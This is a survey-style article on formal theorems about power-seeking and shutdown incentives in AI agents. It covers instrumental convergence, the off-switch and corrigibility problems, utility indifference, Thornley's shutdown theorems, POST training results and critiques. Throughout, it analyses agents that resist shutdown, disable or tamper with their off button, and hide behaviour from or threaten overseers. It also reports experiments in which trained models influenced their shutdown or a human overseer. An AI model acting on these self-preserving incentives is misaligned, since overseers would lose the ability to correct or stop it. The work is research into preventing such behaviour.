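# Formal theorems on power-seeking and shutdown incentives in AI agents

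## The informal arguments and the mathematics used to test them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers expect capable agents to gather power and resist shutdown, whatever task people give them. Power here means resources and freedom of action that serve many goals. Philosophers and computer scientists began making informal arguments for this view in about 2007. Since 2015, a few of them have restated parts of the argument as theorems about simple mathematical agents, partly to answer colleagues who thought the whole concern was confused.

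### The case for convergent subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He gave the example of a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot ranks possible futures by the chess it plays in them. It can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so futures in which that happens rank near the bottom. A robot able to foresee those futures will choose actions that make them less likely, even though survival is not one of its programmed goals. By the same reasoning, such systems would seek more space, time, matter and energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

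Omohundro used an argument from economics to support his view that future systems would rank outcomes consistently. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent maximises expected utility when it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by how probable the agent thinks it is. An agent whose choices don't fit this description can waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws from themselves.

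The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), was less sure that AI agents would correct their inconsistent beliefs, since an agent gains little from doing so if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. But he kept the main conclusion of the earlier argument and named it the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom recommends humility about what a superintelligence's final goals would be, but not about the means it would use to pursue them.

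Bostrom qualified his arguments. His case for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals concern the future, and software that can copy itself may place little value on any one copy. An agent that faces rivals of similar strength, or that has no efficient way to turn raw matter into something useful, may find expansion not worth the resources.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarised the argument by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he directed the argument at what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and a machine optimises it. Such a machine avoids shutdown because being shut down would make it fail at its objective, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

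### The charge of projection

Critics replied that this picture reads human nature into machines. In a 2018 Popular Science essay, *We're told to fear robots*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker said it confuses intelligence with motivation. He argued that humans have desires for dominance and wealth alongside their ability to reason because they evolved through natural selection, a competitive process, and that an engineer designing a reasoning system need not include those desires. Pinker also thought the disaster scenarios were self-refuting. They assume that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that the machine could rewire brains but not understand what its owners meant. He wrote that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

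In the September 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued from biology that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female orangutans, for example, are clever but do not seek dominance, while male elephants fight for it because only the strongest mate. AI systems, they argued, never went through natural selection and so had no reason to evolve a survival instinct.

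Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she argued that a generally intelligent machine would acquire its objectives along with common sense and social judgment, and that these would temper how it pursued them, though she said she could not prove it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she drew on research into embodied cognition, the study of how thought depends on the body, and found nothing in it to suggest that "pure rationality" can exist apart from emotion and culture.

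These critics hold different positions. Pinker, Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence serves whatever goals it is given. Bostrom starts from nearly the same premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, and his paper opens with a warning against projecting human motives onto machines. He also disliked the word "drive", pointing out that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. Mitchell rejects the premise. Showing that self-preservation can follow from a goal with no instinct behind it answers Pinker's objection but not hers.

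Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, makes a narrower objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves it searches, so extra computing power could never lead it to stop anyone from unplugging it. That seems right about chess programs, but it has much less force against a system that can run commands on a computer or write to the people who operate it.

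### The exchange of 2019

The Scientific American article set off an argument on Facebook, which is preserved in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell opened with a claim about a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choices. In his example, the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human might, with some small probability, switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best solution for the agent includes pressing the button.

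LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He replied that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective and some way to add more. He added that physical attack could stop even a very clever machine, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win given equal computing resources. He compared Russell's worry to predicting that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

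Zador asked who had decided that disabling the human was optimal. He argued that people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that a robot strong enough to ignore both could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that he had described the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

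Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher who in effect moderated the debate, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can close the gap between the objective they write and the one they mean. He said it was not clear that they can, though it seemed reasonable to think they would learn how. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. LeCun doubted that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour as strongly as built-in ones do. He also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. Russell saw no evidence that designers could write the right objective ahead of time, and cited Facebook's abandoned pursuit of clicks as a case where they had not.

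Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, thought both camps had missed the question. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, he said they should have fixed an environment and a set of beliefs about the agent's objective, and then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal. Mathematics can answer that question, at least once someone has chosen the environment.

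The dispute also continues in its older, informal form. In April 2026 a writer for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, and he answered with the argument from subgoals. The writer was unimpressed by the test Hinton was drawing on, in which researchers had told the chatbot to pursue one goal at all costs and given it an email explaining its coming shutdown.

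### An MDP with four states

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

In a simple example, a robot begins in a state called Start, where one action leads to Desk and another leads to Off. From Desk the robot can stay or go to Kitchen, and from Kitchen it can stay or go back to Desk. Off is a terminal state, so the robot stays there whatever it does. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. This robot has eight policies because it has two choices in each of three states.

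To compare policies one needs a way to add up rewards over time. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The value of a policy from Start is

R(Start) + γ R(next state) + γ² R(the state after that) + …

When chance affects the moves, the value is the average of this discounted sum over all the paths the robot might take. The value is therefore an expected utility, with the discounted sum as the utility. An optimal policy has the highest possible value.

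Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for each step it spends in Kitchen and 0 anywhere else. If it goes to Desk, then to Kitchen, and stays there, it earns 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. If it goes to Off, it earns 0. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown, even though the reward function includes no penalty for Off.

If the reward is instead −1 for each step in Desk or Kitchen and 0 in Start and Off, every policy that keeps the robot running from Start has a value of −0.9 − 0.81 − …, or −9. Shutting down has a value of 0, so the optimal policy goes straight to Off.

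The discount rate γ can also determine whether the robot shuts down. If Kitchen has a reward of 1, Off has a reward of 0.5, and the others have 0, then staying on is worth γ²/(1 − γ) and shutting down is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Staying on is therefore better exactly when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the values are 8.1 and 4.5, so the robot stays on. At γ = 0.4 they are about 0.27 and 0.33, so it shuts down even though the rewards are the same.

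No theorem could show that every reward function favours staying on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore proved results about most reward functions. They counted the ways of swapping rewards among states and defined a measure of an agent's options, which they call POWER.

The robot above always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the state and must act on beliefs about it. For example, a robot with a broken camera might judge it 70 per cent likely that it is in Kitchen. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, however, that an agent in an ordinary MDP can ignore uncertainty about rewards. If the robot thinks Kitchen is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, it behaves as if Kitchen were worth the average, 1. This holds only while the robot can learn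 nothing more about its rewards. A human who reaches for the off switch may be giving it information about them, and the paper builds on that exception.

### What a proof can settle

Russell's coffee problem illustrates what the mathematics adds to the informal argument. Let delivered coffee be worth 1, ignore discounting, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off on the way. The expected value is 1 − *p* if the robot leaves the human alone, and 1 if it first presses a button that disables the off switch. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, however small.

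The model can represent Zador's retaliation as a probability *q* that pressing the button gets the robot destroyed before it delivers. Pressing is then worth 1 − *q*, so the robot presses only if *q* is smaller than *p*. The model can represent LeCun's safeguard as a penalty *c* for harming the human, which makes pressing worth 1 − *c*. If *p* is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop the robot from pressing.

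All three men could accept all three calculations. They disagreed about how large *q* would be for a powerful machine, and whether designers could attach a *c* to every harm that matters. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that designers could, arguing that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Zador's force field shows the difficulty, since a penalty for harming the human does not stop a robot from sealing off its own switch. The algebra makes the disagreement explicit, but it does not supply the numbers needed to settle it.

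The mathematics does not test some of the objections. An MDP defines the reward function separately from the agent's skill in pursuing it, so no theorem about MDPs can count against Mitchell's doubt that the two are separable in anything generally intelligent. The theorems also assume optimal policies. Turner and colleagues defend this as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents" and expect later work to extend the theory to the learned policies that training produces. LeCun's remark about systems trained in advance concerns learned policies, so the theorems do not address it.

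*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, notes that an aim useful for most possible goals may be useless for the unusual ones that developers actually instil. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that certain aims would help agents reach their goals and that agents will pursue those aims. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This gap between the two claims disappears in an MDP, because the reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, but it returns when we ask whether a particular reward function describes a particular machine.

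### Where the papers appeared

Thorstad says that theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. If so, where they published matters, because each kind of venue has different judges. Workshops are small meetings, usually attached to a larger conference, that accept early work after light review. In machine learning, the main track of a big conference is the most prestigious venue. Anonymous reviewers read each submission, and the organisers reject most of them. Philosophy journals send papers to referees, who judge the argument and may take many months. A preprint is a paper that its authors post themselves, before or without any review.

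The table also lists some papers that supply the models. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, posed the shutdown problem, which is how to design a competent agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, set out the framework behind the off-switch game. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the power-seeking results in 2022, as did Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023.

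| Paper | Year | Venue | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | 2008 | First AGI Conference, proceedings | Advanced AI systems will protect themselves and gather resources unless designers counteract it |
| Bostrom | 2012 | *Minds and Machines*, philosophy journal | A wide range of final goals leads agents to the same intermediate aims |
| Soares and colleagues | 2015 | Workshop at the AAAI conference | Adjusting an agent's utility function makes it, at best, indifferent to its off switch |
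| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | NeurIPS, main track | A robot can serve a reward function that only the human knows |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | 2017 (preprint 2016) | IJCAI, main track | A robot unsure what a rational human wants has reason to leave its off switch working |
| Turner and colleagues | 2021 (preprint 2019) | NeurIPS, main track | Given certain symmetries in the environment, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open |
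| Turner and Tadepalli | 2022 | NeurIPS, main track | Similar tendencies hold for many decision procedures that are not optimal |
| Krakovna and Kramár | 2023 | Preprint | Under simplifying assumptions, trained agents are also likely to avoid shutdown |
| Bales and colleagues | 2024 | *Philosophy Compass*, philosophy journal | Power-seeking arguments need closer attention to the goals that real systems will have |
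| Thorstad | 2026 | Preprint | Neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a catastrophic degree of power-seeking |

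## Designing an agent that does not care about its off switch

If most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, a designer could try to remove that reason without changing the goal. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong explored this in their 2015 workshop paper *Corrigibility*. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

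Most of the paper concerns a simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button. The designers want the agent to pursue one goal until someone presses the button, and then a different goal, shutting down. An online essay, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, calls these the on-goal and the off-goal. The agent should not block the button or press it itself, and any agents it builds should also shut down when someone presses the button.

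### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The paper's main candidate is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. This method adds a compensating term to the off-goal so that shutting down is worth exactly as much to the agent as continuing to run.

Suppose a factory robot expects 10 units of utility from working and 1 from shutting down, and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. Disabling it guarantees that the robot keeps working but takes effort that reduces utility by 1, so the robot disables the button for an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 makes the robot press the button itself, because pressing it with the same effort is worth 20 − 1 = 19, while leaving it alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.

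A fixed reward of 10 would balance the two goals only until something changed the value of working. The compensation therefore depends on the robot's action *a*:

compensation(*a*) = expected on-goal utility if nobody presses the button − expected off-goal utility if someone does

Both expectations assume that the robot has taken action *a*. If it leaves the button alone, the compensation is 10 − 1 = 9, and the robot gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Disabling the button or pressing it is worth only 9 because of the effort, so the robot leaves it alone.

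But the robot now loses nothing from a bad shutdown. Suppose the button's cable has frayed and repairing it would lower the robot's utility by 0.1. Repairing the cable is worth 9.9 and ignoring it is worth 10, so the robot ignores it. Or suppose the robot can gain 0.5 by selling the brakes it needs for a safe stop. Without brakes, a shutdown would wreck the factory, for an off-goal utility of −50. The compensation rises to 60.5 to cover the loss, so the sale is worth 10.5 whether or not someone presses the button, and the robot sells the brakes. Soares and his colleagues showed that an agent of this kind behaves as though nobody could ever press the button. They concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

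### Interruptions during learning

Utility indifference is a formula for an agent that already has its goal. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a paper at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong considered agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the reward it earns outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to teach it that.

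"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption as making an agent follow a policy chosen by the operator, such as standing still, instead of its own. The probability that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1 during training. It has to rise slowly, because a robot that fetches boxes, for example, can't learn what the task is worth if it never gets to finish. A learning agent is safely interruptible if its own policy, learned from this interrupted experience, converges to the policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped.

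Q-learning, a standard algorithm, meets this definition. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and after each move it shifts the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over every action available there. Suppose the robot gets no reward for stepping outside, values fetching boxes at 1 once it is there, and values standing still at 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for stepping outside is 0.9, whatever the operator then makes it do. If sorting indoors is worth 0.6, the robot goes out.

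The algorithm Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) in its target, where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next, instead of a maximum over actions. If the operator stops the robot on half its trips, the target averages 0.45, and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong changed Sarsa so that it picks a′ from the robot's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different action.

The proof concerns the long run and assumes that an interruption only overrides the robot's actions. If people interrupted the robot by taking the boxes away, Q-learning would lower its estimate of the value of going outside, as any other learner would. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out two more limits. The result does not extend to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action.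 It also ensures only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still generalise badly and resist after training. They cite a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues in which Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed interruptions, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist them.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The 2015 paper assumed agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, asks whether weaker assumptions lead to the same problem. He models an agent after training, so his framework has states and actions like an MDP's but no reward function. The agent has beliefs about which trajectories (sequences of states and actions) might follow from each choice, and preferences over both trajectories and lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories).

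He places this agent in a state with three options. If it chooses Leave, someone presses the shutdown button with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. These options change nothing else. His main theorem has six conditions, and for each one he asks whether designers could avoid the conclusion by building an agent that violates that condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Thornley's view of dropping it |
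|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence (menu-independence) | The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available | Utility indifference does this, with known faults |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | Perhaps feasible, but unlikely to help |
| Better Chances (monotonicity) | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | The agent could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |
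| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and judges its present options accordingly | The agent could not think one step ahead |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it | Perhaps feasible, but unlikely to help |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not mind having tampered with the button, only what follows | Natural to try, but gives no real assurance |

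If, for example, *f* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.9, Backward Induction implies that the agent treats its three options as mixtures of a pressed and an unpressed outcome, with a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of the pressed one. Under the two indifference conditions, the pressed outcome is equally good whichever option led to it, and so is the unpressed outcome. By Better Chances, the agent then ranks Prevent first if it prefers the unpressed outcome and Cause first if it prefers the pressed one. Any preference between the two outcomes, however slight, therefore leads the agent to tamper reliably with the button.

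An agent that tries to cause its own shutdown is also a problem. The four-state robot that lost a point for every step it kept running was one such agent, since it went straight to Off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such agents as fairly safe but not very useful.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley proved that such agents are rare if their preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before shutdown, in either a short trajectory or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent ranks a pair equally, adding a fact to either trajectory makes it prefer that trajectory.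 It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, and it has a reason to care about the button in the other 30 or more.

Thornley's remaining theorem shows why the time and energy that tampering usually takes may not deter a patient agent. A useful research agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If its preferences are complete and transitive, and a day with no discoveries adds nothing, it will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

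Thornley also distrusts training that punishes tampering. An agent can hide its behaviour, mislead people, make threats or build a decoy button, and training against each of these tricks might leave it averse to them but not to others. An aversion that was strong enough in training might also fail when the agent has much more to gain from tampering.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

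Thornley's remedy is to give up completeness. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No numerical scale can represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to equal both plain mint and mint with chips, which have different values.

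*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step trajectory, however good or bad either is.

Thornley argues that an agent satisfying POST would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Outside a toy environment, he says, a competent agent gives every trajectory length some probability under each option, so it chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths. He adds a condition that he thinks any competent agent will meet, that it won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, a customer who doesn't care which flavour a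 wheel lands on won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. Together with POST, extended from trajectories to lotteries, this condition implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

His example is a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
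|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting does, whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown. Thornley's argument assumes that the agent must give up something to resist, which he thinks is almost always true.

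A stronger condition, Neutrality+, determines the agent's choice when one option is better in short runs and another is better in long runs. The agent adds up each option's utilities across the possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. The designers set the relative scale of those utilities through training. For example, the agent might choose between earning the user one dollar now and investing that effort to earn three dollars later, if it is still running. Taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 across a short and a long run, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

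Neutrality+ avoids one fault of utility indifference. In the factory example, keeping the brakes scores 10 + 1 and selling them scores 10.5 − 50, so a robot whose preferences account for the damage keeps them. But the robot still won't mend the cable, because that would mean giving something up to make a short run more likely. Thornley deliberately aims only at shutdown, not at the rest of corrigibility.

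Thornley also discusses cases where the guarantee fails. A neutral agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient, and he would handle this by having several buttons. A harder case is an agent that treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips, instead of 2, from a long run after resisting. Neutrality then no longer settles whether the agent resists, and on equal scales Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a token effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist with as few resources as possible and almost certainly fail. In his example, its chance of a long run rises from 0.1 to 0.1001. This answer depends on how the agent interprets the evidence, so it gives weaker assurance than the proof does elsewhere.

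*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also proposes keeping preferences about shutdown separate from other preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot learns human preferences. It attaches a shutdown variable to every option and requires that preferences about the variable and preferences about the rest of the option do not depend on each other.

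### Training agents to be neutral

An MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, so ordinary training gives an agent no reason to choose lengths at random. Thornley and his co-authors therefore hide information from the agent, which turns the problem into a POMDP. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment, can't tell which episode it is in, and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. They call the scheme Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). In episode *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

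λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, N counts the earlier episodes of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two episodes were both short. A third short episode multiplies the reward by 0.9, and a long one multiplies it by about 1.11. An agent that could remember would alternate. One that can't does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting all it can within that length, and Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy does this.

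"Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice" scores agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of how long to run before shutdown. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an agent that picks each with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The first experiments used very simple agents in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves between cells, collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and took little longer to become useful than agents trained with a conventional reward.

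*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to neural networks and tests them on gridworlds they had not seen in training. The researchers trained agents with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, and ran each setting five times. With a conventional reward, the agents scored 0 on neutrality, and 0.667 (PPO) and 0.635 (A2C) on usefulness. With DReST, neutrality rose to 0.747 (PPO) and 0.769 (A2C), and usefulness rose to 0.742 for both. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorising the training maps. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice versions of the task. On 1,000 new prompts, it picked the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never picked a worse option.

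These tests measure POST, but the safety argument depends on Neutrality. In June 2026 the team posted a more direct test of Neutrality, also under the title *Towards shutdownable agents*, on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. In each of the test's 500 prompts, they could influence the chance of shutdown, which would raise their expected score overall but lower their score at every trajectory length. An agent that maximises its expected score would influence the chance of shutdown, while a neutral agent would not.

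| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

Training moved Qwen past 0.5 and Llama further below it, so the models did not simply become random. In control prompts where influencing shutdown was better at every length, Qwen favoured it, as the theory predicts, but Llama was reluctant, so it had partly learned a general aversion to influencing shutdown. In an earlier test, where the smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to lengthen its run, training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

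The results support the claim that training on POST pushes a model towards Neutrality, but the trained models are still far from the theorem's agent, which never influences shutdown. If Qwen picked options with the probabilities it assigned, it would still influence shutdown on roughly three prompts in ten. The models are small by the standards of 2026, and they chose from labelled options rather than acting in a real environment. The team plans tests on agents that operate computers.

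POST also doesn't guarantee anything about new agents that the agent builds. The team answers that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't go to the trouble of hiding that it was building other kinds, so people could probably notice and intervene.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the proof of Thornley's main theorem but disputes what follows from it. He considers the theorem as part of an argument that AI threatens human survival, which he says depends on whether it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe. He drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

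Thorstad's main objection starts with an example. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner asks, it would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human can make that request, and argues that this addition changes two things.

Changing what an agent believes or what it cares about can change whether it prefers to shut down. Suppose an agent expects 10 from carrying on, counts a catastrophe as −1,000, and thinks the chance of one is 0.1 per cent. Carrying on is worth about 9, well above a shutdown worth 1. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5 per cent, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent prefers to shut down. In the off-switch game, the agent similarly defers because it is uncertain. An agent that values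 human wishes will not be indifferent between tampering after a request and complying with it, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training.

Both points depend on the agent's goals. An agent that wants only paperclips learns from the request that people may stop it, but not that carrying on would be bad for paperclips. Thorstad recognises this and says that anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe must defend the assumption that agents will care so little about people. Thornley had argued that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks this falls well short of what is needed, since his dog doesn't always do what he wants but still wouldn't kill him. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence in case efforts to align agents and to make them averse to resisting shutdown both fail. A backup like this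 can be worth having even if such a failure is unlikely, provided it takes few resources.

Thorstad thinks this neutrality sacrifices too much reward. Suppose a gridworld offers 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A conventional agent presses the button that delays shutdown and collects 100 coins. A neutral agent picks between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares an agent only with the best it could do in the length it chose. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long run increases. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

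Thornley had answered a version of this comparison in 2025, using a case in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than save the $10 and lose the windscreen. The POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own preferences it makes no mistake. This argument defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's user may well prefer the long run.

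Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that deployed agents, which face uncertain outcomes, would not choose at random between shorter and longer runs. Such agents would behave like ordinary maximisers that believe they can't affect when they shut down, and the investment example shows that they can still plan ahead. This argument works where the agent only needs to use its time well. It doesn't cover cases where the user would accept a small loss to get more time, because a neutral agent won't give up one coin for a better chance at a longer run worth a hundred. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much this reduces usefulness in practice.

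### Replacing one reward with five

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead attributes the problem to combining everything the designers want into a single stream of reward. Nayebi considers POMDPs with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which it receives a reward of 0 forever. It can tamper with its reward, after which it receives more than twice the highest ordinary reward at every step. Finally, some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a small positive reward.

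Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the highest ordinary reward is 1 per step, tampering gives 2.5 per step, and catastrophic states give 0.1 per step. An agent that doesn't tamper can get a total of at most 10, while tampering gives 22.5 from the next step onwards. In a catastrophic state where tampering isn't possible, staying on is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0, so the agent stays on. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions for the shutdown button across every environment of this kind. Much of that conclusion is already in the premises, which stipulate that catastrophe gives more reward than shutdown. The result is a warning about reward functions with that flaw, and designers may not know whether theirs has it.

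His alternative is to score the agent separately on five things, ranked from most to least important:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that change what it could achieve on a range of other goals
5. doing its task

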